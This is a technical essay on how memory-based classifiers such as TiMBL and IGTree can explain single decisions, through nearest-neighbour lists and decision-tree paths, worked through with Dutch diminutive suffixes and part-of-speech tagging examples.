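# Explaining a classifier's decision by its decision-tree path and its nearest training examples

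## Memory-based classifiers and the explanation of a single decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a word in a sentence to "noun" or "verb". An explanation of a single decision tells a user why one particular input received its class. It can consist of the sequence of tests the program applied to the input, or the stored examples from which it extrapolated. In *MBT*, Daelemans, Zavrel and colleagues (1996) listed "explanation capabilities" among the advantages of their part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels every word of a text with its syntactic category. They claimed both kinds of explanation for it, writing that a path through the tagger's decision tree can explain its behaviour, and so can the nearest neighbours "from which the decision was extrapolated".

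They did not test this in their three experiments, which used text from the Wall Street Journal. The experiments compared the accuracy, speed and memory use of different versions of the method, measured how accuracy grew with the amount of training text, and tested the complete tagger, which labelled 96.4 percent of 200,000 test words correctly. No one in the experiments was shown a decision-tree path or a list of nearest neighbours, and the paper includes no example of either.

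### How the tagger decides

The tagger represents each input as a list of feature values, where a feature is a property that every input has. For a known word, it uses four features: the tag it gave to each of the two preceding words, the tags that the word itself can take, and the tags that the next word can take. For example, the word *once* occurs in the first two million words of the corpus 330 times as an adverb and 77 times as a preposition or conjunction, so the feature for its own possible tags has the value "adverb or preposition, more often adverb". The class is the word's correct tag in the sentence. A training case is a stored list of feature values with its correct class.

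k-nearest-neighbour classification works from the training cases directly. The program measures the distance from the new input to every stored case, takes the k closest, and outputs the class that is most common among them. In the simplest version the distance is just the number of features on which two cases differ. A feature weight refines this by making a mismatch on one feature cost more than a mismatch on another. A classifier that keeps its training cases and works in this way is a memory-based learner.

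To classify a case with a decision tree, a program starts at the root, tests one feature, follows the branch for the value it finds, and repeats this until it reaches a node that gives the class. The path is the sequence of tests along the way. The 1996 tagger uses IGTree, a decision tree that compresses a memory-based learner's cases and tests the features in one fixed order. Each node also holds a default class, the most frequent class among the training cases that reach it, and the program outputs this class when no branch matches.

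The paper's main practical purpose was compression. Daelemans and colleagues found that, with 100,000 training words, IGTree tagged 10,000 test words in 29 seconds, while the weighted nearest-neighbour search took almost 50 minutes. Both methods tagged 96.0 percent of the words correctly, but the tree took up only 35 kilobytes, compared with 977 for the nearest-neighbour method.

But the same compression makes the 1996 claim harder to support. IGTree drops the feature values that it does not need to settle a class, so the tree no longer contains the full training cases, and the program can list neighbours only if someone also keeps the original cases. Even then, it would find them through a distance search that the tagger did not use to choose the tag. In *Memory-based Language Models*, van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues (2025), who use the same algorithms to predict the next word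 of a text, acknowledge that they can show only the distribution of outcomes and the depth of the path from a pruned IGTree. The two explanations of 1996 thus belong most naturally to two different classifiers, one of which approximates the other.

### Where memory-based learning came from

Daelemans and van den Bosch (2009), in *Memory-Based Learning*, trace the method to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and by Cover and Hart in 1967. Cover and Hart proved that, as the amount of data approaches infinity, copying the class of the single nearest case produces at most twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. This result does not guarantee anything about any one output from a finite set of cases.

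In *Toward memory-based reasoning* (1986), Craig Stanfill and David Waltz built on the technique to argue that machine reasoning should rest on recalling specific past episodes. Most researchers at the time assumed instead that a program should hold expert knowledge as rules. Their own system pronounced English words by recalling past examples, and it ran on the Connection Machine, a parallel computer fast enough to make such experiments practical.

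Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, then presented a general framework and addressed the practical problems of storage and errors in the stored cases. Their storage-saving version did well on several real databases, but its performance fell quickly as errors in the feature values increased, so they added a significance test to screen out noisy cases.

The Dutch and Belgian researchers behind the tagger mostly kept every training case instead. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel found that accuracy tended to fall when they removed atypical cases from memory on four language tasks. Decision trees, which abstract away from rare cases, also often did worse than the full memory. The researchers attribute this to the many small families of exceptions in language, which a program cannot reliably tell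 apart from noise. Keeping every case also helps with explanation, because the learner can produce any case that bore on a decision, including atypical ones.

### The running example: Dutch diminutives

The tagger's classes and features take some knowledge of grammar to follow, so a smaller task will serve better for working through cases. It comes from the manual of TiMBL, the Tilburg Memory-Based Learner, a software package that implements both nearest-neighbour search and IGTree. The task in Daelemans, Zavrel and colleagues (2002), in *TiMBL*, is to choose the right diminutive suffix for a Dutch noun. Dutch speakers add such a suffix to mean a small one of something, and it takes five forms, which are the five classes:

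| Suffix | Example | Formed from |
|---|---|---|
| *-tje* | *baantje* | *baan* (job) |
| *-je* | *huisje* | *huis* (house) |
| *-etje* | *mannetje* | *man* (man) |
| *-kje* | *woninkje* | *woning* (dwelling) |
| *-pje* | *raampje* | *raam* (window) |

Twelve features describe the noun's last three syllables, four for each: whether the syllable carries stress, its onset (the consonants before the vowel), its nucleus (the vowel) and its coda (the consonants after the vowel). Take *bijbaan*, a side job. It has only two syllables, so the first four features hold a mark for "empty". The next four are stressed, *b*, *ij* and no coda, and the last four are unstressed, *b*, *aa* and *n*. With the class *-tje* attached, that list is one training case. (The data use phonetic symbols in place of the spelling.)

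The data contains 2,999 training nouns and 950 test nouns, with no noun in both sets. On its default settings, TiMBL chose the right suffix for 920 of the 950, or 96.8 percent. Different nouns can have the same values for all twelve features, and 39 of the test nouns matched a training noun in this way.

### Entropy, information gain and gain ratio

*Man* and *baan* both end in *n* but have different vowels, and they take different suffixes. *Raam* has the same vowel as *baan* but a different final consonant, and it takes a third suffix. From a few such pairs, one would suspect that the end of the noun matters most. TiMBL arrives at the same ranking by calculation, and both kinds of explanation depend on the results. The nearest-neighbour search uses them as feature weights, which determine which stored nouns count as near, and IGTree uses them to order its tests.

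The starting point is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the class is before one knows anything about the noun:

H(C) = − Σ P(c) · log₂ P(c)

The sum runs over the classes c, and P(c) is the share of training cases in class c. Five equally common classes would give log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The diminutive data give 1.62 bits because some suffixes are much more common than others (455 of the test nouns take *-tje* and only 16 take *-kje*).

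Information gain is the amount by which entropy falls, on average, once one knows the value of a feature f:

IG(f) = H(C) − Σ P(v) · H(C | v)

The sum runs over the values v of the feature, P(v) is the share of training cases with that value, and H(C | v) is the entropy of the class among those cases. The gain for the coda of the last syllable is 1.28 bits, so knowing it alone removes nearly four fifths of the original uncertainty and leaves 0.34 bits.

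Information gain has a known flaw, which Daelemans and colleagues illustrate with a hospital database that includes a patient number. The number identifies every patient, so it "predicts" every diagnosis in the training data perfectly, and it is worthless for the next patient. Gain ratio, which Ross Quinlan introduced for decision trees, corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the feature's own values, known as the split info:

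GR(f) = IG(f) / si(f), where si(f) = − Σ P(v) · log₂ P(v)

The last coda has 43 different values and a split info of about 3.93 bits, which brings its gain ratio to 0.325. The correction can reverse a ranking. The onset of the last syllable yields almost five times as much information as its stress (0.214 bits against 0.046), but the onset takes 64 values and stress only two, and after division stress comes out slightly ahead. These are the gain ratios of all twelve features:

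| Syllable | Stress | Onset | Nucleus | Coda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Second from last | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Last | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.185 | 0.325 |

The last coda and the last nucleus have by far the largest weights, and every other weight is below 0.053. A stored noun that differs from the new one in its final consonants is therefore farther away than one that differs in its last onset, its last stress and all four features of the third-last syllable, all six together. The path in IGTree tests the last coda first and the last nucleus second.

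Weighting the features makes a large difference to accuracy. Daelemans and colleagues classified each noun in the combined data by comparing it with all the others, and got 87.2 percent right when every feature counted equally and 96.0 percent with gain-ratio weights. A finer measure of similarity, under which two consonants can be partly alike, reached 97.5 percent with all twelve features and 97.0 percent with only the stress, nucleus and coda of the last syllable. Weighting by plain information gain also raised the tagger's accuracy, from 92.5 to 96.0 percent. The possible tags of the word itself get a weight of 0.82, and no feature of the context gets more than 0.23.

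Still, gain ratio only reduces the problem of the patient number. Suppose each of the 2,999 training nouns had a serial number as a thirteenth feature. Its information gain would be the full 1.62 bits and its split info would be log₂ 2,999, or about 11.55 bits, giving a gain ratio of 0.14, the third-highest weight of all. This would not affect the nearest-neighbour search, because a new noun's number would mismatch every stored number and so add the same amount to every distance. IGTree, however, would test the last coda, then the last nucleus, then find no branch for the new serial number and output the default class without testing the other ten features.

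TiMBL's weights are also limited as an explanation of a single decision, because the program computes each weight once, over the whole training set, and applies it to every noun. As the manual points out, this averaging hides values that are rare but highly informative. TiMBL also assesses each feature in isolation, so if two features carry the same information, both receive full weight and their joint influence doubles. From the last coda's weight of 0.325, a user can learn something about Dutch nouns in general and about how the program compares them, but not whether the coda was what mattered for a particular noun.

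### Trace, justification and counterfactual

Users who ask "Why did this noun get *-etje*?" may want different things. A user who wants to know what the program did needs a trace, a record of the steps it carried out to reach the output. A user who is deciding whether to accept the suffix needs a justification, a reason to believe that the output is correct. A user who wants to know what would have had to be different for another suffix to come out needs a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that receives a different class.

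The wording of the 1996 claim, which refers to the neighbours from which the tagger extrapolated, best fits a trace. A trace can be complete and accurate even when the output is wrong, as in an example from the 2025 language model. Van den Bosch and colleagues gave the model the words "membrane was synthesized", and it predicted "by" as the next word, where the original text had "through". The software listed the 20 stored contexts behind the prediction, all at the same distance from the input. All of them matched the input on "synthesized" but on neither of the two preceding words. Most continued with "by", and none with "through". The list fully accounts for the prediction but is a rather weak reason to believe it, since the contexts share only one word with the input. A user could notice this, but only by assessing the strength of the evidence, which is not part of the trace.

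Advocates of example-based explanation often want it to justify a decision. McSherry (2011) describes an important benefit of case-based reasoning, a family of methods that solve new problems by reference to earlier ones, as the ability to justify a solution by actual experience, for instance by showing the user a similar previous case. Unlike a rule induced by a program, the earlier case is a real event with a known outcome. But it supports the new conclusion only to the extent that the two cases are alike in the respects that matter, and in a memory-based learner the feature weights determine what counts as alike.

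TiMBL can print how many of the nearest neighbours belong to each class, and in its manual Daelemans and colleagues suggest using these counts to assign a certainty to a decision. For one test noun the neighbours split 43 to 20 in favour of *-tje* over *-etje*, and for another 12 to 3 in favour of *-je*. The second majority is proportionally larger, but its four-fifths share means a four-fifths chance of being right only if outputs with such majorities are right about that often, and the manual does not report a check of this.

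The test results give better grounds for accepting a decision, and they vary considerably by class. TiMBL was right 453 of the 454 times it output *-tje*, but 9 of the 17 times it output *-kje*. The program ran the same procedure in both cases, and a user who saw one *-kje* decision with its neighbours could not tell that such outputs are wrong almost half the time. Conversely, a Dutch dictionary that lists *mannetje* gives an excellent reason to accept *-etje* for *man*, but doesn't show how the program arrived at it.

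A counterfactual can likewise describe either Dutch or the classifier. In Dutch, replacing the short vowel of *man* with a long one gives *maan* (moon), whose diminutive is *maantje*. The direct way to find out whether the same change would move the classifier from *-etje* to *-tje* is to run it on the altered noun.

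## Reporting the nearest stored examples

A nearest-neighbour explanation lists the stored cases whose classes the program counted to choose its output. Because the program used exactly these cases, the list is faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the program reached its output. But to interpret the list, a reader also needs to know how the program measured distances and counted votes.

### Distance, retrieval and voting

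By default, TiMBL uses the weighted overlap distance. For a new input X and a stored case Y, it is:

Δ(X, Y) = Σ wᵢ · δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the features, wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and δ is 0 if the two cases have the same value for that feature and 1 if they do not. The distance is thus the total weight of the features on which the cases differ. With gain-ratio weights, two Dutch nouns that share all twelve values are at distance 0, and two that share none are at distance 0.875. (For a numeric feature, δ is the difference between the two numbers divided by the feature's range in the training data.)

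The program then collects the neighbours. Aha and colleagues first described the algorithm with k as the number of cases to collect, but in TiMBL k is the number of distinct distances. Daelemans and van den Bosch picture the stored cases as lying on rings around the new input, with k as the number of rings to include, starting from the innermost. With k = 1, the default, the program takes every case on the innermost ring, which may hold one case or several dozen. This makes for a better explanation, because a program limited to three cases would have to pick arbitrarily among ten at the same distance, and the user would never learn of the other seven.

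Each neighbour counts as one vote, and TiMBL outputs the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, it adds the next ring and counts again. If they still tie, it outputs the class that is more frequent in the whole training set or, if both are equally frequent, the one that appears first in the training file. Daelemans and colleagues report five ties among the 950 test nouns, all of which TiMBL resolved correctly. When there is a tie, the innermost ring alone does not account for the output.

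### Two outputs worked by hand

In the manual, Daelemans and colleagues print the neighbours of several test nouns in phonetic symbols. One noun ends in the unstressed syllables *te-leu-gen*, so its main stress must fall on an earlier syllable, which the twelve features do not cover. TiMBL found a single nearest neighbour for this noun, at a distance of 0.0997233. The neighbour's transcription fits *geheugen*, the Dutch word for memory.

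| Syllable | New noun | Stored noun | Mismatches and their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | *te*, unstressed | *ge*, unstressed | onset 0.02755 |
| Second from last | *leu*, unstressed | *heu*, stressed | stress 0.04770, onset 0.02447 |
| Last | *gen*, unstressed | *gen*, unstressed | none |

The two nouns differ on the second, fifth and sixth features. The weights of these features, 0.02755, 0.04770 and 0.02447, add up to 0.09972, the distance that TiMBL printed. These three are a quarter of the features but carry only about 11 percent of the total weight. TiMBL correctly gave the new noun the suffix of *geheugen*, *-tje*.

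The four nearest neighbours of another test noun, *bruid* (bride), are *ruit* (window pane), *kruid* (herb), *schuit* (barge) and *fluit* (flute), all at a distance of 0.0428. Each differs from *bruid* only in the onset of the last syllable, a feature with a weight of 0.0428. The overlap distance treats all mismatches on a feature alike, so *ruit*, which only lacks the *b*, is no nearer than *schuit*. This is also why the rings tend to hold many cases. When the nearest cases differ from the input on a single feature, every stored case that matches on all the others is equally near.

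### A split vote

For the test noun *faun* (the mythical creature), the neighbours voted 43 to 20 for *-tje* over *-etje*, and *-tje* was again correct. TiMBL output the same suffix for *tuin* (garden) based on one neighbour. A user who saw only the two labels would have no reason to treat these decisions differently. The counts show that *-etje* was a serious alternative for *faun*, with almost a third of the votes. Daelemans and colleagues suggest using such counts to find a second-best option.

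The manual gives only the counts for *faun*, but the weights make it fairly clear that the 63 neighbours were other one-syllable nouns ending in *n*, with a different onset and vowel, at a distance of 0.043 + 0.185 = 0.228. These would include both nouns like *maan* (moon), which take *-tje*, and nouns like *man*, which take *-etje*. There are too few vowels for so many stored nouns to differ from *faun* in the vowel alone. Nouns that shared its vowel and its *n* would hardly ever take *-etje*, because Dutch uses that suffix after short vowels.

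So the program probably found no stored noun that matched *faun* on the vowel, the feature that separates these two suffixes. It got the right answer because *-tje* is more common among one-syllable nouns in *n*. A user would need to see the neighbours, or at least their distance, and not just the vote count, to know that the evidence came from nouns that differed in an important respect.

### Graded similarity between values

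The overlap distance has no way of treating the vowel of *faun* as closer to that of *maan* than to that of *man*. The modified value difference metric, which goes back to Stanfill and Waltz, does this by comparing the classes that go with each value. For two values v₁ and v₂ of the same feature:

δ(v₁, v₂) = Σ |P(c | v₁) − P(c | v₂)|

The sum runs over the classes c, and P(c | v) is the share of training cases with value v that belong to class c. The result is 0 if the two values have the same class proportions, and 2 if they have no class in common.

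Daelemans and colleagues illustrate the file formats of TiMBL with a toy set of twelve small objects, and one of the features is the number of holes in the object. The class shares are:

| Holes | Nut | Screw | Key | Pen | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| One | 0.500 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |

For "one" and "two", the differences are 0.500, 0, 0, 0.167 and 0.667, which add up to 1.33. "None" and "one" are 1.67 apart, and "none" and "two" are 2 apart. The metric thus orders the three values sensibly, although it uses only the classes of the objects and no information about numbers.

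With this metric, the neighbours can change completely. The nearest case may match the input exactly on fewer features than another stored case if its mismatching values are close. The rings also become much smaller, because two mismatches on the same feature rarely add exactly the same distance, so Daelemans and colleagues recommend a k above 1. On the diminutives, accuracy with gain-ratio weights rose from 95.8 percent at k = 1 to 97.4 percent at k = 5.

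But the neighbours also become harder to interpret. Two vowels count as close if they tend to occur with the same suffixes, whether or not they sound alike. The measure is also erratic for rare values. If two consonant clusters each occur once in the training data, their distance is 0 if the two nouns happen to take the same suffix, and the maximum otherwise. TiMBL therefore has an option to use the overlap distance for values below a chosen frequency.

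### Votes weighted by distance

When k is larger than 1, the neighbours lie at different distances, and a user of TiMBL can give the closer ones more say. The method that Dudani proposed in 1976 assigns the following weight to a neighbour at distance d:

w = (d_max − d) / (d_max − d_min)

Here d_min and d_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours in the set. TiMBL also offers inverse distance, 1/d, and exponential decay, in its simplest form e^(−d).

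The choice of weighting can determine the output. Suppose k = 3 and each ring holds one neighbour: a noun with *-je* at distance 0.05, and nouns with *-etje* at 0.10 and 0.15. With equal votes, *-etje* wins by two to one. Under Dudani's method the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, so *-je* wins. It also wins with inverse distances, by 20 to 16.7. With exponential decay, the weights are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, so *-etje* wins.

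A user would see the same three neighbours at the same distances whichever voting rule the program used. Under Dudani's method, the farthest neighbour in the list has no vote and only sets the scale for the others. To follow the decision, a reader therefore has to be told the rule.

No voting rule is best in every case. Daelemans and colleagues cite a comparison by Zavrel in which weighted voting often beat equal votes, and Dudani's method mostly did best. On the diminutives, Dudani's method reached 96.6 percent accuracy with the overlap distance at k = 3, slightly more than any result with equal votes and that distance. With the value difference metric at k = 5, however, it reached 96.5 percent, while equal votes had reached up to 97.5 percent with that metric.

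### What TiMBL can print

TiMBL can output most of the information needed to follow a decision, but the user has to request it piece by piece. It has separate options for the neighbours, the distance of the nearest one, the class counts, the settings and the value differences, while the feature weights appear by default. The later manual page *timbl* (2017), by van der Sloot and van den Bosch, also lists a summary of the neighbours at each distance and a confidence score.

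In the TiMBL manual's examples, the program prints the neighbours' feature values but not their classes, so the user must also print the class counts to see how the vote went. TiMBL prints at most 500 neighbours unless the user raises the limit, although all the neighbours vote.

A subtler problem comes from a shortcut that lets the program skip the rest of the search when a stored case matches the input exactly. With k = 1 this makes no difference, because nothing can be nearer than an exact match, but with a larger k it leaves out neighbours that would otherwise have voted. Printing the neighbours switches the shortcut off, so a user who classifies with the shortcut and then reruns the program to get the neighbours may see an explanation of a slightly different decision.

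### The weights determine which cases are near

The example of *faun* also shows how much the program's choice depends on the feature weights. Suppose the memory contains only two nouns, *fout* (mistake) and *maan*. *Fout* differs from *faun* only in its final consonant, and *maan* only in its onset and vowel. If every feature counts equally, *fout* is at distance 1 and *maan* at distance 2, so the program wrongly gives *faun* the suffix of *foutje*. With gain-ratio weights, *fout* is at 0.325 and *maan* at 0.228, so the program correctly gives it the suffix of *maantje*. In both cases, showing the nearest neighbour would be a faithful explanation of the program's choice.

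Differences of this kind explain why the gain-ratio weights raised accuracy from 87.2 to 96.0 percent at k = 1. At k = 3, accuracy was 95.9 percent with the weights and 73.6 percent without them, presumably because without the weights the second and third rings bring in many nouns whose final consonants differ from the input's.

Different sets of weights can be about equally accurate. Information gain also gave 96.0 percent at k = 1, and a third method, based on the chi-squared statistic, gave 95.9 percent. These methods can still rank the same neighbours differently. Under gain ratio, a mismatch on the onset of the last syllable adds slightly less to the distance than a mismatch on its stress, but under information gain it adds far more. Two equally accurate programs could therefore justify the same suffix with different nouns, and their accuracy would give no reason to prefer one set of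 nouns to the other.

### Which shared property mattered?

*Bruid* and its four neighbours share eleven of the twelve features, including the vowel and the final consonant. Eight of these are empty because the nouns have only one syllable. The list does not show which shared feature was responsible for *-je*. Other nouns in the manual suggest that it was the final *t*: *stoot* (push) has a different vowel but also ends in *t* and takes *-je*, while *tuin* has the same vowel as *bruid* but takes *-tje*. A user who saw only *ruit*, *kruid*, *schuit* and *fluit* might just as well conclude that the vowel was responsible.

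A known objection to explanation by similarity is that similarity does not identify which of the properties shared by similar examples are relevant. *Toward an Explanatory Similarity Measure for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Latourrette, 2000) reports this criticism. Feature weights are the most studied remedy, but Latourrette considered the problem still open.

One of the test problems in that paper shows why weights may not be enough. Each example has six features, and its class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth is 1, and 0 otherwise. The example (2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1) is in class 1 because its first two values are equal. Changing the second value to 1 gives (2, 1, 1, 3, 2, 1), which is in class 0. Changing both of the first two values to 3 gives (3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 1), which is in class 1 for the same reason as the original. Without weights, the example with the wrong class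 is nearer to the original, because it differs on one feature instead of two.

Gain-ratio weights make matters worse here. Across all 432 possible examples, neither the first feature nor the second gives any information about the class on its own. TiMBL assesses each feature in isolation, so it would give both a weight of zero, and only the fifth feature would count. All 108 examples with the same fifth value as the original would then be at distance 0, and 72 of them are in class 0. The program would output the wrong class, and the neighbours it listed would match the input on a feature that had nothing to do with the right class.

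Latourrette's own solution was to count two examples as similar if they satisfy the same rules. The rules are unknown in practice, so the program estimates them by checking which pairs of stored examples it can generalise from without contradicting a third. In tests on artificial problems with error-free data, this did best on the more complex problems. However, the computation grows with the cube of the number of stored examples.

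In *The Explanatory Power of Symbolic Similarity in Case-Based Reasoning*, Plaza, Armengol and Ontañón (2005) note that case-based reasoning systems usually explain a decision by showing the most similar case, but that a user may find it hard to see which aspects of a complex case were relevant. Their program builds a description of those aspects while it searches. It starts with an empty description, which fits every stored case, and adds features of the new problem one at a time, choosing the most discriminating one at each step. It stops when all the cases that still fit belong to one class, or when no remaining feature can separate them. The user receives the class, the description and the cases that fit it. In an example about identifying marine sponges, the description was the absence of gemmules (a sponge's internal buds) and a particular shape of skeletal needle.

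The description is faithful in this program because the program used it to select the cases. One could also print what TiMBL's neighbours have in common, but this would describe the neighbours, not the search. TiMBL selected them by adding up weights, and some of the features they share may not have affected the result.

### Inputs with many features

A reader can compare two Dutch nouns on twelve features in a few seconds, but not two documents on ten thousand. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the common view that nearest-neighbour classifiers are self-explanatory "overly simplistic". They argue that a list of neighbours can be impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features of unclear importance, and look instead for sufficient reasons, which are sets of feature values that determine the class regardless of the other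 features' values.

Another problem is that the distance to the nearest case can approach the distance to the farthest one as the number of features grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that this happens under broad conditions, mainly that the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average.

Suppose, for example, that a program compares cases by the unweighted overlap distance, and that the cases have m independent features, each of which matches with a probability of one half. Two cases then differ on m/2 features on average, with a standard deviation of √m/2, which is 1/√m of the average. This ratio is 29 percent for 12 features and 1 percent for 10,000, so with 10,000 features nearly all stored cases are about equally far from the input. The program can still report the nearest neighbour correctly, but that neighbour is hardly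 more similar to the input than any other case.

In simulations, Beyer and colleagues found that the effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 features. They also describe exceptions, such as when a stored case matches the input exactly, the input falls within a tight cluster of cases, or the features depend so closely on one another that they amount to a single one. The diminutives have twelve features but do not seem to show the effect. The last vowel and the last coda carry 58 percent of the total weight, so any noun that differs on both is at a distance of at least 0.51, while the ten nearest distances printed in the manual run from 0 to 0.18. Beyer and colleagues advise checking for a clear separation of this kind on a sample of typical inputs. For a single decision, a program could print the average distance to the neighbours next to the average distance to all stored cases.

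Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each case appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always k, but with many features the counts become very uneven. A few cases, which they call hubs, appear in a large number of neighbour lists, while others appear in hardly any.

In one experiment, researchers drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. They measured the unevenness of these counts by skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and positive when a few values are very high. The skewness was 0.12 with 3 features, 1.54 with 20 and 5.45 with 100. In 50 real data sets, it also tended to rise with the number of features (a rank correlation of 0.62), though less sharply than in the random data.

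A stored case may therefore be listed largely because it is a near neighbour of most cases. A doctor shown a former patient's record as the nearest case would probably assume that it is particularly relevant to the current patient. That assumption would be much less justified if the program had offered the same record for hundreds of other patients, but the doctor couldn't tell this from a single explanation. The program could easily report how often each neighbour appears in other lists.

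Radovanović and colleagues point out that hubs do not arise if the program takes all cases within a fixed distance instead of the k nearest. But Daelemans and van den Bosch note that a fixed distance may include no cases, or every case in memory.

### What has to accompany the list

The neighbours, their classes, their distances and the voting rule together determine the output. A reader who has all of these can repeat the vote, and one who also has the weights can check each distance, as with *geheugen*. Few other explanations allow such checks, and readers can no longer make them if a system replaces the nearest cases with examples that users find more convincing.

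Training nouns outside the list of neighbours also affected the output, because TiMBL computed its weights from all 2,999 training nouns and those weights helped determine which nouns were near. The list also does not show that any particular neighbour was needed. If one of the 43 nouns that voted for *-tje* had been missing from memory, *faun* would almost certainly have received the same suffix. Measuring how much a single case matters requires a separate test.

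Besides the list, a reader therefore most needs the metric. *Fout* and *maan* were both faithful explanations, each under its own weights, and only the weights show that the first program treated a final consonant as no more important than an onset. The overlap distance is easy to report, since the whole metric for the diminutives consists of twelve numbers. The value difference metric is harder to report because the last coda alone has 43 values, which form 903 pairs, each with its own difference. A program could instead print only the differences used to compute the distances of the neighbours it shows, which is at most twelve numbers for each neighbour.

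## Reporting the path through a tree

A path explanation lists the tests that an input passed in a decision tree, and the class at the node where it stopped. If the program used that tree to classify the input, the list is faithful, because the program carried out exactly those tests. A path is also easier to read than a list of neighbours. A Dutch noun in the diminutive task passes twelve tests at most, and a reader can follow them without knowing any distances or voting rule. But the path alone doesn't show how many training cases support the answer, or why the tree contains these tests.

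### How IGTree builds and searches a tree

Daelemans, van den Bosch and Weijters (1997), in *IGTree*, describe the algorithm as a way to compress the training cases without losing their classes. It builds the tree in six steps:

1. Rank the features by information gain or gain ratio, once, over the whole training set. Every path tests them in this order.
2. Put all the training cases at the root.
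3. If all the cases at a node have the same class, make the node a leaf with that class and stop.
4. Otherwise, store the most frequent class as the node's default, and divide the cases by their value for the next feature, with one branch for each value that occurs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at every new node until no features are left. (If cases with identical values still differ in class, the leaf takes the most frequent one.)
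6. Prune the tree by removing every leaf that has the same class as its parent's default.

To classify an input, the program follows the matching branches down from the root until it reaches a leaf or finds no match, and it never goes back to try another branch.

Paths differ in length because of step 3. As Daelemans and colleagues explain, the 1996 tagger first tests the possible tags of the word itself. It tests the surrounding words only while the class is still undecided, so the length of the path shows how much context the program used.

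### A tree built from seven nouns

Suppose a memory holds just seven nouns: *maan*, *baan*, *tuin*, *man*, *raam*, *huis* and *fout*. The nouns are real, but the training set is invented. Each noun has three features, its onset, vowel and coda. Their gain ratios come to 0.83 for the coda, 0.63 for the vowel and 0.62 for the onset, so IGTree tests them in that order and builds these nodes:

| Node | Training nouns that reach it | Class |
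|---|---|---|
| Root | all seven | *-tje* (default) |
| Coda *n* | *maan, baan, tuin, man* | *-tje* (default) |
| Coda *n*, vowel *a* | *man* | *-etje* |
| Coda *n*, vowel *aa* | *maan, baan* | *-tje* (removed by pruning) |
| Coda *n*, vowel *ui* | *tuin* | *-tje* (removed by pruning) |
| Coda *m* | *raam* | *-pje* |
| Coda *s* | *huis* | *-je* |
| Coda *t* | *fout* | *-je* |

The new input *kan* (jug) has the coda *n* and the short vowel *a*, so it reaches the leaf that holds one training noun, *man*, and the program correctly outputs *-etje*. The path is "coda *n*, vowel *a*".

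*Faun* also follows the branch for *n*, but none of the four nouns there has its vowel, which sounds like the *ou* in *fout*. The program stops and outputs the default, *-tje*. This is correct too, but the evidence is weaker, since only three of the four nouns in *n* take that suffix. If the user sees only "coda *n*", they can't tell that the program looked for the vowel and didn't find it. This is presumably why the 1996 claim refers to the path "with associated defaults".

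van den Bosch (2006), in *All-word prediction as the ultimate confusable disambiguation*, describes IGTree as functionally equivalent to a language model with back-off smoothing. Such a model predicts a word from the few words before it, and falls back on a shorter stretch of text when it has never seen the longer one. A default class is the same kind of fallback. It answers for a less specific description of the input, and the explanation should show how much less specific.

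Pruning makes this harder to see. *Laan* (avenue) ends in *-aan*, like two of the training nouns, both of which take *-tje*. That is about the best evidence available from seven nouns, but the leaf for *aa* is gone, so the program stops at the node for *n* and outputs the default, as it did for *faun*. The two inputs now have the same path, although only *laan* matched stored nouns on the vowel. Pruning changes the explanation but never the output, since the removed leaf had the same class as the default.

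The TiMBL manual by Daelemans and colleagues contains an example of this, a pruned tree for a toy set of twelve objects, with class counts at each node. The node for large objects has counts of one key, two pens and two pairs of scissors, and its default is "pen". A large object without holes gets its class from this node, apparently by two votes out of five. In fact the training data contain exactly one large object without holes, a pen, and the unpruned tree has a separate leaf for it. Paths used as explanations should therefore come from the unpruned tree, which outputs the same classes.

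A leaf isn't necessarily better evidence than a default, though. IGTree makes a leaf as soon as all the cases at a node have the same class, so a single case is enough. *Kam* (comb) reaches the leaf for *m* after one test and gets *-pje* because the only stored noun ending in *m* is *raam*, but the correct diminutive is *kammetje*.

### When the path and the neighbours disagree

In the 1996 comparison, IGTree was as accurate as the weighted nearest-neighbour search and far faster, but programs with the same accuracy need not give the same answers. Each was wrong on about 400 of 10,000 words, so they could have disagreed on as many as 800. With the seven nouns as training examples and the gain ratios above as weights, they disagree on *faun*. *Fout* differs from *faun* only in the coda, which puts it at a distance of 0.83, while *maan*, *baan* and *tuin* differ in both onset and vowel, which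 puts them at 1.25. The neighbour search therefore picks *fout* and outputs *-je*, while the tree outputs *-tje*. (With the weights from the full data, *maan* was nearer.) The programs can disagree in this way because two smaller mismatches can outweigh a larger one in the neighbour search, whereas IGTree excludes any noun with a different coda, whatever else it has in common with the input.

In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans and colleagues give counts that show how often this happens. One of their tasks was to decide whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. In "eats pizza with a fork" it belongs with the verb, and in "eats pizza with anchovies" with the noun. In 184 of the 2,390 test cases only the neighbour search was right, and in 111 only IGTree was. Because there are only two classes, the programs disagreed in exactly these 295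 cases, or 12 percent. In tagging, the number of words they got right differed by just 84 out of 104,616, but on 964 words only one of them was right.

If a developer ran IGTree for speed and retrieved neighbours separately to explain its outputs, the neighbours would favour the opposite answer in about one in eight of the phrase decisions. A careful user would notice those cases. In the rest, the neighbours would seem to confirm the output, even though IGTree had not used them.

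Daelemans and colleagues wrote in the 1997 IGTree paper that the trees "cannot be used to find the nearest neighbors", because a node doesn't record how many training cases it represents or which ones.

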